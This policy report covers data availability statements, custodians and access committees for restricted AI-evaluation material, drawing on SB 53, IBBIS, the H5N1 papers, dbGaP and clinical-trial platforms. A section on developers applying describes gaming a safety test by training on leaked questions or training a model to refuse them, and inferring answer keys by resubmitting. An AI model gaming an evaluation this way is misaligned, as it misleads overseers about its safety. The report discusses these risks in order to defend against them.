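- *A framework for linking literature-based knowledge integration and infrastructure-supported knowledge integration* (2026) reports an attempt to get the data and code behind 37 studies. Two had usable material online. Requests produced usable material from one more, and 30 authors did not reply.
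- *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) covers 35 datasets from education research that their owners had offered on request. The researchers obtained 18. Most of the failures were unanswered emails.
- The clinical study *Data sharing statements* reports that 31% of authors who offered data on request ultimately gave access. This overstates the result. The researchers emailed 419 authors, and the 43 who were able or willing to share are 31% of the 137 who replied but only 10% of everyone contacted. The researchers also asked only whether the authors would share, and never requested the data themselves.

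These studies differ in field and method, so their average would mean little, but even the best result is no better than even odds. In Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026), David Moher of the University of Toronto argues that journals should stop accepting promises to supply data on request.

Most of this evidence is about individual authors who receive an unexpected email, so it does not show that a committee would do better. It does give some reason to think that the contact point matters. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, which analyses requests to brain-imaging researchers, found that a reply was less likely when the request went to the address printed in the paper, or when the two sides did not know each other. An outsider who wants to check an AI evaluation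 will often not know the evaluator and have only the printed address.

### What recent studies actually wrote

AI evaluators have no standard form for data availability statements. Hong and colleagues do not mention the logs of their trial with novices in their statement, while Marshall and colleagues offer the full set of BioTIER prompts on request.

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) give far more detail in *BioDisclose*. They sent 480 prompts to each of five AI systems and graded the 2,400 responses by how much hazardous biomedical detail each one disclosed, from a refusal to a complete procedure. The grades determine what they will release. They can generally release refusals and general explanations after routine screening, may need to redact responses with some technical detail, and withhold complete procedures from open release. They can release the grades separately from the text, so a reader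 could recompute the published rates without seeing anything dangerous. They also plan to publish their grading rules, analysis code and redacted versions of the prompts.

For the restricted material, Zhu and colleagues expect applicants to state their purpose, intended use, institution and plan for handling the data. Approved users should agree not to pass the material on or use it to make models more capable, and they may receive only the part they need. These terms are sensible, but Zhu and colleagues do not name a custodian, a committee or an address for applications. They also give no reply time, and say only that they "may" provide the material. The only contact in the paper is the corresponding author's email address, so applicants would have to apply to an author directly.

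Medical statements can be more precise and still leave decisions about access to an interested party. *Safety and efficacy of bio-engineered, autologous dermo-epidermal skin grafts*, a trial of a treatment for burns, offers data for five years to qualified researchers who have a valid proposal and sign an access agreement, but the sponsor may decline any request at its discretion. In one of PLOS's examples, from the French nutrition study NutriNet-Santé, researchers send requests to a shared address and a steering committee reviews them.

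| Statement | Who receives requests | Main terms | Reply time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Not given | Purpose, institution and data handling plan; no redistribution | Not given |
| *Semaglutide versus placebo in individuals with poor weight loss after bariatric surgery* | Corresponding author | Further ethics approval in some cases | Two weeks for a first response, up to six months for a final one |
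| *Safety and efficacy of bio-engineered, autologous dermo-epidermal skin grafts* | One person's email address | Valid proposal and signed agreement; sponsor may refuse at its discretion | Not given |
| NutriNet-Santé, in PLOS's guidance | Shared address | Applicant from a public institution; committee approval and signed agreement | Not given |

The non-profit would do well to combine Zhu and colleagues' graded release, the semaglutide trial's reply times and NutriNet-Santé's shared address.

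### California's rule for redactions

Some AI developers have a legal duty that resembles the journals' requirement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report.

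A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the "character and justification" of any redactions in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This is stricter than the journals' rules in some ways. It allows redactions only on the listed grounds, whereas PLOS describes its examples of sensitive data as incomplete. The retention period is also more definite than anything in PLOS's or the Medical Research Council's policies, and an explanation of a redaction is more useful if the original text still exists. Contamination is not among the grounds, so a developer that wanted to redact questions for that reason would probably have to call them a trade secret.

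The duty to explain applies "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". An exception like this is necessary because describing exactly what was redacted can reveal the redacted information. If a report stated that a developer had removed a method for getting past one particular filter, attackers would know which filter to study. But the developer decides how much it can safely explain, at least initially.

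A larger weakness is that the rule covers only redactions from documents the law requires. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments and results, not the assessments themselves. A summary can leave out every test question and transcript without redacting anything, so the duty to explain would probably not apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that lawmakers had dropped the testing disclosures in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

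The law also gives outsiders no right to apply for the unredacted text. The transparency report must give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer need not show them anything. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. SB 53 mainly ensures that a developer keeps what it redacted and gives some account of it, rather than directing readers to the data as a journal's statement is supposed to do.

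SB 53 does not bind the non-profit, which trains no models of that size. The non-profit could still adopt the law's useful parts by explaining each redaction and keeping the originals for five years.

### A weak statement and a strong one

Suppose the non-profit is in a hurry and writes this:

> The test questions and transcripts contain sensitive information and are not publicly available. They are available from the corresponding author on reasonable request.

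Many published papers have statements like it. A better version, with the names and links left blank, might read:

> We wrote 200 troubleshooting questions and put each to the model ten times, producing 2,000 transcripts.
>
> - Public, at [permanent link]: the model version and safeguards, the overall and holdout scores, an account of how experts wrote the questions, ten example questions that do not count towards the score, a log of our prompt changes, and our scoring code with invented scores to run it on.
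> - Restricted, at [archive]: 130 ordinary questions with their answer keys and 1,300 transcripts, and the scores for each question. If a developer trained on these, later results would be misleading. Researchers who do not work for or advise an AI developer may apply.
> - Restricted, at [archive]: 30 questions with their answer keys and 300 transcripts. Two biosecurity specialists judged, using the standard at [link], that these could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. Only specialists the archive has vetted may apply.
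> - Restricted, at [archive]: our exact prompts and fine-tuning method, which could help someone obtain dangerous answers, and the individual answers of our human experts, whose privacy we promised to protect. Researchers may apply for either, under separate conditions at [link].
> - Private: 40 holdout questions with their answer keys and 400 transcripts, which we use to detect whether a model has trained on the others. Our contract with the developer also prevents us from sharing our fine-tuned copy of the model or the developer's standing instructions.
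>
> We have withheld one further finding for safety reasons and reported it to the developer.
>
> Applications go to the archive's data access committee at [shared address]. No author or developer sits on the committee or can veto its decisions. Applicants must state their purpose and security arrangements, and sign an agreement not to redistribute the material or train a model on it. The committee will acknowledge an application within two weeks and decide within 60 days. The archive will keep the restricted material, and we will keep the private material, for at least five years.

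The most important change is that requests now go to the archive's committee instead of an author. In the weak version, access depends on one author, who may leave, lose the files or prefer not to have the result checked. The archive already holds the material, so its committee can answer without the author's help. The sentence about vetoes covers the gap in PLOS's rule that the food retailers' agreement exposed. If the developer did have a veto, the non-profit would have to state that instead.

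The strong version replaces "sensitive information" with several separate reasons, each of which can be checked in a different way. A biosecurity specialist can read the 30 hazardous questions and decide whether they meet the standard. The weak version wrongly implies that the 130 ordinary questions are dangerous too. Its single reason would also justify refusing everyone, whereas the strong version lets a university researcher apply for most of the test without specialist vetting.

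The questions add up to 200 and the transcripts to 2,000, so readers can check that the non-profit has not left any out. The weak version does not mention the holdout set, the prompts or the fine-tuned model, so an applicant would not know to ask for them.

"Reasonable request" leaves the applicant to guess what the author would consider reasonable. The strong version states the conditions in advance, so a refusal has to cite one of them. The non-profit chose the 60-day limit itself, but it is not unrealistic. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* reports that 22 of 118 authors supplied data, taking 37 days on average and 83 at the longest. A committee vetting applicants will need longer for the hazardous questions than for the ordinary ones. If 60 days is too short, the non-profit should state a longer limit that the committee can meet.

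The line about a further finding is deliberately vague because a fuller description might lead an attacker to the weakness. This follows the exception in SB 53. The non-profit should leave the line out if even a vague mention would be dangerous, and add a description once the developer has fixed the problem.

The strong statement is much longer, and a journal or developer may want to shorten it. The non-profit could move the list to the archive's public record and keep the link, the reasons and the committee's address in the report. Before publishing, it should ask someone the committee does not know to send a test application to the printed address, because the statement is false if nobody replies within two weeks.

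## Choosing who holds the restricted material and where it can be used

Under the strong statement, applicants go to an archive with its own committee, but the non-profit still has to find an archive that will take its material, which may be harder than writing the statement. Research archives mostly exist to share data, and few are likely to employ someone who can judge whether an answer key would help an attacker. The non-profit needs a custodian that is independent of the author and the developer, can keep the material secure, is affordable and will still exist in ten years. None of the obvious candidates does well on all four requirements.

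### Five possible custodians

Leaving the restricted material with the author takes the least effort, but it is the worst option, for the same reasons that PLOS does not accept an author as the only contact.

A university lasts longer. The University of Würzburg guarantees that it will keep data in its research repository for ten years, backs the data up daily and stores copies in separate places. Its own researchers can deposit data if someone covers the costs, and it may accept data from others on request. It promises only to try to give notice before deleting anything. A university's committee would probably be independent of a small outside evaluator, but less independent of a professor at the same university or an AI developer that funds its computer science department.

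General repositories store files well but often let the author decide who gets access. At Rodare, a German research repository, applicants justify their request on the *Access request* form, which is then forwarded to the record's owner. If the owner agrees, the applicant receives a secret link by email. Zenodo, which PLOS Biology recommends for dual-use code, also lets the depositor decide. These repositories keep files from being lost, but depositors can still leave requests unanswered. An evaluator could fix this by depositing the files under an account that a committee controls, but a link sent by email would still be too weak a safeguard for the 30 hazardous questions.

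A specialist non-profit can have the expertise that a general repository lacks. The best example is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a small organisation in Geneva that works on preventing the misuse of biology. Its main weakness is funding, because it has to pay expert reviewers for as long as people keep applying for access.

Government institutes can offer the strongest security, and some already test AI models before release. They do not depend on developers for income, though they may depend on them for early access to models. Their priorities can also change with the government. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States gave its institute a new name and mission. An archive's purpose should be more stable. Freedom of information laws may also apply to what an institute holds, so an evaluator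 should ask which exemptions would cover the material before handing it over.

| Custodian | Independence | Security | Cost to the evaluator | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | None | Whatever the author already has | Low, apart from time spent on requests | Poor |
| University | Good for outside evaluators, weaker for its own staff | Varies from ordinary storage to secure environments | Moderate | Good, often for a fixed term |
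| General repository | Poor if the depositor decides | Enough for mildly sensitive data | Low | Good |
| Specialist non-profit | Good if its staff and funders have no stake in the result | Good if built for hazardous material | High, unless a donor pays | Depends on funding and a successor |
| Government institute | Good towards developers, weaker towards ministers | Usually the best | Probably low | Good for the institution, less certain for its mission |

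An evaluator can use more than one custodian. ImmPort, an American archive of immunology data, provides the guide to studies with sensitive clinical or genetic records, while a separate repository at the National Institutes of Health handles access to them. The non-profit could similarly list everything it has in one place, leave the ordinary questions and transcripts with a university, and place the hazardous ones with a specialist body. An applicant who wanted both would have to apply twice, but the university would never have to judge a biosecurity question.

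### Three ways to use the material

The custodian also has to decide what an approved applicant gets. It can send a copy, let the applicant work on the material inside a secure research environment, or run the test or analysis itself and return only the results.

Applicants get the most use from a copy because they can work with familiar software and check everything. ImmPort lets researchers download controlled data once they have proved their identity, had their purpose approved and signed a data use agreement. But the custodian cannot get a copy back. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that someone who has a complete AI model trained on biological data can remove its safeguards and pass it on without anyone noticing. Once a model is fully public, they add, some version of it will probably always be available. A file of test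 questions is much smaller than a model, so it is even easier to pass on.

Some archives allow access to data only inside a secure research environment. SOMAR's *Data Access Application Guide*, from a social media archive at the University of Michigan, sets this rule for data from its US 2020 study. The custodian can usually record what users do and inspect results before they leave the environment. This protects large datasets well, because nobody can memorise the records of thousands of people, but it works less well for a hazardous answer key, which a reader may be able to remember after seeing it once. Who gets to read the 30 hazardous questions therefore matters more than which computer system they use.

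When the custodian runs the test, the applicant doesn't see the questions or the answer key. SecureBio already works much like this when it tests a developer's model on private questions and keeps the solutions. Carter and Butchello recommend a similar approach for biological AI tools, in which developers host a model on their own servers and users send queries without receiving the model. Because the developer can monitor and stop this use, it can safely give more people access. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structure of proteins, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the full model.

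Returning only results does not fully protect an AI test, because most commercial models run on the developer's servers and the tester has to send every question there. A developer that logs the questions will have all of them, including the 40 in the holdout set. It could also work out parts of the answer key. Suppose a model scores 98 out of 130, and the developer resubmits it with a change that makes it skip question 57. If the score falls to 97 and nothing else has changed, the original answer to question 57 was correct. A custodian can make this harder by limiting the number of runs and rounding the scores. To protect the questions themselves, it needs either a contract that forbids the developer to log them or a copy of the model on its own computers. Cryptographic and hardware methods may eventually offer stronger guarantees.

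### What suits questions, transcripts and participant data

The best mode for test items depends on why someone wants them. A developer or rival evaluator that wants to know how a new model scores needs only the result, so the custodian should run the test. A researcher who suspects that the questions are badly written has to read them but doesn't need a copy. The non-profit could let that researcher read the 130 ordinary questions in a secure environment. It should let vetted specialists read the 30 hazardous ones under closer supervision, perhaps in a room at the custodian's office.

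Transcripts belong in a secure environment too. Someone who wants to check the grading of 1,300 answers has to read at least some of them and may want to try a different scoring guide. Many evaluators now use an AI model to help with grading, but if the applicant sends the transcripts to a commercial model, the transcripts leave the secure environment and may reach the developer that the non-profit wants to keep them from. The custodian would have to provide a model inside the environment and the computers to run it. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders offer free or cheap computing to people who host biological AI tools under proper access controls, and evaluators would benefit from the same help.

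An applicant with a narrower purpose could send the custodian a grading script and receive a table of scores. This would protect the transcripts better, but the applicant could not look at the odd cases where grading mistakes are most likely.

How participant data should be shared depends largely on how much the records reveal. A table of the human experts' scores, with codes in place of names, could go to an approved researcher under a data use agreement if there are too many experts for anyone to guess who is who. Logs of a volunteer's chat messages and searches reveal more and should stay in a secure environment. Returning only results works better for participant data than for questions. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether volunteers with more laboratory experience did better needs only a few averages, which the custodian can calculate without revealing any individual's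 record.

Zhu and colleagues do not say which mode they would use for their hazardous prompts and responses, but their ban on redistribution suggests that users would receive copies. Providing copies may be the only practical option for a small team with no custodian.

### How *Science* published a paper with restricted data

IBBIS became a custodian because of a paper that *Science* published in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders so that nobody can simply buy the gene for a toxin. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways the screening software did not reliably catch. They worked with the companies to improve the software before publishing.

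*Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that a US biosecurity official read an early version at a workshop in 2023 and told Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, "You probably don't want to distribute this." In a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann recalls that the companies had a fix within two weeks and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how.

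Disagreement among the experts it consulted was one cause of the delay. Twist Bioscience, a company that took part, says in its slides *DNA synthesis screening* that the most cautious reviewers often have an outsized influence, because authors remove information until everyone is satisfied. The company proposes a more precise vocabulary, with separate labels for information that takes an hour to find online and information that only a few deep experts know. The non-profit's two specialists could use such labels when they decide which questions are hazardous.

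The journal, by contrast, wanted more detail. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. In the podcast, Horvitz gives a milder account, saying that the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. In both accounts, explaining why the details were missing did not satisfy the journal.

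The researchers responded with a system of tiers, which IBBIS helped to refine and now runs. Tessa Alexanian, a coauthor who works at IBBIS, describes three tiers of restricted material in the podcast:

1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught.
3. The software that the team used to produce them.

Each tier would save an attacker more work than the one before. The team asked how much easier each item would make an attack, compared with what was already possible with public tools. This comparison also allowed the team to publish more. Alexanian says the final paper restored a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint.

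Horvitz describes the procedure in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If it approves, the applicant signs a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms and receives the data. According to Alexanian, the committee gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think the decision is wrong. IBBIS sends out copies of the data, and its main protections are the committee's judgement and the contract.

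IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, although Microsoft's account gives no date or criterion for this. If IBBIS cannot continue, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews in perpetuity. The endowment is modelled on one that funds a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. Microsoft does not disclose the sum, so outsiders cannot judge how long the money is likely to last.

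*Science* accepted all this as part of the published paper. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The decision is a better precedent for AI evaluators than any general policy on sensitive data, because the editors agreed to restrict data specifically to prevent deliberate misuse.

The custodian is less independent than it could be. One of the paper's authors works there, and two others work for the donor that funded the endowment. However, an endowment gives a donor less influence than an annual grant, which the donor can threaten not to renew. Microsoft's account does not name the members of the IBBIS committee. An evaluator that copied the arrangement should publish its committee members' names and exclude its own staff and the developer's from the committee.

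How well the system works in practice is harder to judge. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up to the first study, also sends readers to IBBIS for its supplementary data. Its data statement names the hazard and the custodian in two sentences, but it links only to the IBBIS home page and gives no reply time. The paper also doesn't report how many people have asked for data from the first study, or how many the committee has refused. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether a committee handles requests better than authors, who ignored many of them in earlier studies.

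Some people need the details long before a journal publishes anything. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes a consortium that has written data-sharing agreements for this purpose. Its members have already responded together to the Microsoft study and to another on toxins, and it is setting up a permanent working group. An AI evaluator needs a similarly fast way to get details to the developer, separate from the slower process for giving researchers access.

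### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

*Science* had faced a similar problem more than a decade earlier, when no custodian was available to hold the restricted material. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers described versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

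Health officials could have used those details to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The US government said it was working on a way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need. Bruce Alberts, then the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on a written, transparent plan for doing so.

No working system for sharing the restricted details was set up. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu experts, who discussed who would hold the details, who would receive them and on what conditions. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. National laws added to the difficulty, since the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*.

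The advisory board reviewed revised versions of both papers in March and reversed its position. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The board judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that countries needed to share information about flu. The lack of a system for sharing the details selectively also contributed, because the only alternative to publishing them to everyone was to keep them from people who could have used them to protect public health.

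In 2025 the researchers brought *Science* a plan much like the one Alberts had asked for in 2011. It included an organisation that had agreed to hold the data, a committee to review requests, a contract for users to sign and funding that was already in place. The editors could examine all of this before they accepted the paper. In 2012, by contrast, governments and journals were trying to design a system while two finished papers waited and the press followed closely.

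The later case was also easier. The DNA companies had already improved their software, whereas nobody could have protected the world's population against a new flu in a similar way. Readers could understand the main finding of the 2025 paper without the restricted files, but the details that the board wanted to remove from the flu papers were central to them. The flu data would also have had to reach health laboratories in many countries at short notice, which is much harder than answering occasional requests from researchers. The success of the IBBIS arrangement with *Science* therefore does not prove that a similar system would have worked for H5N1.

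The non-profit's test is closer to the 2025 case in most respects. Readers can understand its score without the 30 hazardous questions, and few people need to see them. An unfixed weakness in a widely used model would be more like the H5N1 case, because many people might need the details urgently and no remedy would exist yet. In either case, the non-profit should sign an agreement with a custodian before it runs the test. It should also settle who will pay for the reviews, since few small evaluators have a donor like Microsoft.

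## Deciding who gets access and on what terms

Once a custodian holds the material, its committee will need a consistent way to judge access requests from strangers, critics and companies. Archives of medical and genetic records have handled thousands of access requests and publish figures on the results, so evaluators can adopt their procedures and learn from their delays.

### The Five Safes

Many archives use a checklist called the Five Safes. According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), it originally described a system at Britain's Office for National Statistics. The framework's own website, *The Five Safes*, poses a question under each heading, and each question needs some adapting for an AI test:

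- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible? For the non-profit with the 200 questions, this includes whether the work would tell anyone something about the test.
- Safe people: can the committee trust the users to handle the material properly?
- Safe data: what could the data themselves disclose? In medicine the worry is a patient's identity. Here it is a dangerous procedure or a question that a developer could train on.
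- Safe settings: does the place where people use the data limit mistakes and unauthorised use?
- Safe outputs: do the results that leave that place reveal anything confidential? A table of averages might be fine, while a paper that quotes three test questions would not be.

HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* describes the five parts as adjustable controls, not on-off settings. A committee that knows little about an applicant can let them read a few harmless transcripts in a secure environment. A secure environment gives less protection for the 30 hazardous questions, so the committee has to be stricter about whom it approves to see them.

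### Working through a request

The committee should start by finding out who is asking. In a framework for biological AI tools that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in January 2026, Carter and Butchello match checks on users to four levels of risk. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. At the second, the host checks the user's email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At the third, users must also have a reason for access, and the host confirms their identity by a call or government identification and looks for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. At the highest level, users need a specific project, which the host can verify through grant documents, institutional oversight or a colleague who knows the plans. Users who only send queries to a hosted tool go through the checks for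 the level below.

The non-profit could use the third-level checks for its 130 ordinary questions and the fourth-level checks for the 30 hazardous ones. It might also add a stricter check by requiring signed approval from a biosafety officer at the applicant's institution. Carter and Butchello report that companies that make DNA to order often require this approval for risky orders.

The applicant's purpose should be specific enough to show which files the work requires. The Yale University Open Data Access Project, or YODA, shares companies' clinical trial data with outside researchers. Its reviewers ask whether the purpose is clear, whether the data could answer the question, and whether summary figures would be enough (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*). Of the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's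 data, 24 were made at least partly to validate published studies. An evaluator's committee should likewise accept checking the evaluator's results as a good reason for access.

The committee can then look for the smallest subset that would serve the purpose. A smaller subset also takes less time to prepare. One YODA applicant asked for all 123 trials then listed, and narrowed the request after learning that preparing them would take more than six months.

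Security measures can make data harder for honest researchers to use. Johnson & Johnson's data stay on a secure platform, and Ross and colleagues report that users found it hard to navigate and occasionally lost work when programs closed. Researchers abandoned 19 of the 82 projects that received access, in some cases because they lacked the statistical skill to work within the platform. YODA lets applicants ask for a copy of the data if they explain why the platform doesn't meet their needs and how they would protect the data, but it doesn't always agree.

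Applicants and committee members should disclose any conflict of interest, such as a job, a grant, shares or an advisory role. A developer could influence a decision by having its adviser on the committee as easily as by applying under a friendly professor's name. At YODA, the company that owns the data reviews each request without seeing who sent it. It can point out that the data are unsuitable or that it is already doing a similar analysis, but YODA makes the decision.

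YODA's data use agreement forbids approved users to copy or pass on the data, identify patients, or use the data for litigation or commercial purposes. The agreement lasts a year and can be renewed, and researchers can read the template before they apply. An agreement for AI tests should not require users to reach, or avoid, any particular conclusion. It should also forbid them to train a model on the material or paste it into a commercial chatbot. There is some precedent for this in medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now restricts the use of its controlled data for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance to its researchers.

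After the applicant signs, the custodian should log who opens which files. If a test question later appears online, the log narrows down where it came from. But the log also shows which questions a critic is investigating, so the custodian should not share it with the evaluator or the developer unless someone suspects a leak. NIH posts the names and institutions of people who request data from its genomic archive, which adds public scrutiny.

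Finally, someone has to check the results before they leave the secure environment. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* describes a two-step check in which researchers remove anything that might identify patients, then trained staff inspect the files. The University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)* extends this review to AI models that users build inside the university's secure environment. This makes sense for evaluations too, because a grading model trained on the non-profit's transcripts might reproduce them. The checker should remove a quoted test question but leave the author's criticism of it unchanged.

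### How well the established systems work

To use dbGaP (the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes), the genomic archive mentioned above, an applicant needs approval from a signing official at their own institution and then from a committee of federal employees. NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026) reports an average of 4,430 data access requests a year from 1,123 lead researchers. NIH estimates that a first application takes the researcher 45 minutes and the official 30. Access lasts a year, after which the researcher either renews it or closes the project and confirms that the data have been deleted.

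Applicants for restricted genetic data often wait months, much longer than the paperwork would lead them to expect. In the 2014 survey *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 30 of 80 users said their first application took less than three months from start to data, and another 30 said three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* gives an average of two to three months for straightforward applications, partly because the applicant's own university lawyers have to review the contract. Some committees are also faster than others. In a public comment to NIH, one user praised several committees for deciding within three working days but complained that the cancer institute's committee was taking two months, although it had promised 21 working days in its charter.

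People still use the data. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2023) counts more than 2,000 publications a year that cite dbGaP, though some may cite it for reasons other than using restricted data. Known abuse is rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, and some of those violations were mistakes by NIH or the data submitters. The true number may be higher, given that a US government watchdog later recommended that NIH monitor users proactively.

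Clinical trial platforms publish more about what happens to each request. Vivli holds trials from 59 contributors, and CSDR's *Metrics* covers ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, which several drug companies share.

| Platform | Period | Requests | Approved | Refused | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivli | To October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 281 | 646 publications |
| CSDR | May 2013 to about April 2024 | 757 | 484 | 117, including some told to resubmit | 129 proposals |
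| YODA, Johnson & Johnson data | October 2014 to August 2018 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 11 requests |

The YODA publication figure is low partly because most projects were still running. For comparison, *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that BioLINCC, a US heart and lung archive, received 370 requests between 2000 and 2016, and that 30% of them led to at least one publication.

At CSDR, 374 of the 757 proposals (49%) reached the point where the data were ready to use. Gabelica and colleagues (7%) and Tedersoo and colleagues (39%) had lower success rates when they wrote to authors. The comparison is rough because people who write a formal proposal are probably more determined than people who send an email, but it is still decent evidence that asking a committee works better than asking an author.

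At CSDR, 218 applicants withdrew or stopped replying before getting access, nearly twice as many as it refused. Vivli records 865 withdrawals, about three times its refusals. Some applicants will have found that the data didn't suit them, but a long process probably put others off. CSDR has full timings for only four of the 47 proposals it received in 2021, and those took a median of five months. Its review panel needed about one month on average. Much of the remaining time went on the sponsors' checks and on the data sharing agreement, which CSDR says takes much less time when the applicant accepts the standard text.

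An evaluator's committee would have far fewer requests, but it would need people with time to read them. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of data access committee members, 57% reported fewer than ten requests a month, and 71% said the work was not in their job description. NIH spends about $7.5 million a year to run dbGaP's submission and access systems. A small non-profit doesn't need anything on that scale, but it should expect to pay its reviewers if it wants answers within 60 days.

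### What NIH restricts, and for whom

NIH asks the researchers it funds to consider controlled access even for data without names. NIH's *Designating Scientific Data for Controlled Access* gives four grounds:

1. A law, consent form or agreement limits how others may use the data.
2. The data are sensitive, for example because they concern illegal behaviour or a stigmatised trait.
3. Researchers cannot remove enough identifying detail.
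4. A new technique has created a privacy risk that nobody anticipated.

Open sharing may still be appropriate if participants explicitly agreed to it, or if the data contain no identifying details and an institution has judged the risk very low.

In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed requiring controlled access to many kinds of human data, including genomes, health records and individual results from clinical trials. Under the draft, a repository would at least have to review each request in advance, confirm the applicant's identity, meet a security standard and exclude certain countries. Requiring users to register would not be enough. The non-profit could adopt the first three requirements as its own minimum. However, NIH's grounds for restriction concern harm to the people in the data, so they would justify withholding only the answers of the non-profit's human experts, not test questions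 that could help someone harm other people.

The country limits took effect earlier, on 4 April 2025, when NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the agency's controlled-access repositories. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). Experts in genetics and cancer told Yicai Global, a Chinese news service, that this would damage important international projects.

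The notice excludes people based on where their institution is, whatever their nationality. Evaluators should be wary of copying this rule unless the law requires it. It would exclude a biosecurity specialist at a Chinese institution who could find a mistake in the test, but not a reckless applicant at an American university.

### When the developer applies

An AI developer that gets hold of the questions can distort its model's score in either direction. It could raise the score by training the model on the answers. A company that wanted its model to look harmless could instead train it to refuse those particular questions, which would lower the score without making the model safer.

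The developer also has good reasons to apply. It needs to know about dangerous weaknesses, and it may reasonably suspect that a poor result came from a badly written question. It has more to gain from the material than any other applicant, through both legitimate use and misuse.

SecureBio gives developers their results but withholds the solutions, which could be used to raise scores artificially. It also regularly compares each model's scores on a holdout set with its scores on the other tasks, and treats an unusual gap in either direction as a warning. The holdout set has only 40 questions, however, so a gap of ten points could easily arise by chance, and only a large gap would be informative.

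SecureBio also puts canary strings, distinctive sequences of characters that should appear nowhere else, in its tests. If a string appears on a public website, the file has leaked, and if a model can complete the string from memory, the model has probably trained on the file. Developers who want to avoid training on the test can filter out any document that contains the string. But anyone can copy a question without its canary string. The non-profit could still put a different string in each approved user's files, which would help it trace a careless leak.

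SecureBio's contracts forbid companies to train on any part of its evaluations. Outsiders can rarely confirm that a company has complied, since developers disclose little about their training data. SecureBio says its procedures would protect against harmful misuse even if a company broke the contract, and it reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation that lacks adequate protection. The non-profit should also plan for a developer breaking its promise, and replace questions it has sent to a developer's servers.

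### Making refusals fair

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. For example, dbGaP requires a signing official, which an independent researcher doesn't have. Their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated check, to judge legitimacy. The framework therefore lets applicants offer a reasonable explanation when they lack the usual evidence. Another participant stressed that access should be free or cheap.

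Critics complain instead that a committee can use vague criteria to protect the people whose work is under attack. CSDR can stop a proposal over a conflict of interest or "competitive risk", a phrase that could cover almost any unwelcome question, but it has done so only twice in 757 proposals. A committee can discourage a critic just as well by asking for one more clarification every month, so refusal may not be the main danger. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* reports growing concern about opaque decisions and about committees that decide the same kind of request inconsistently.

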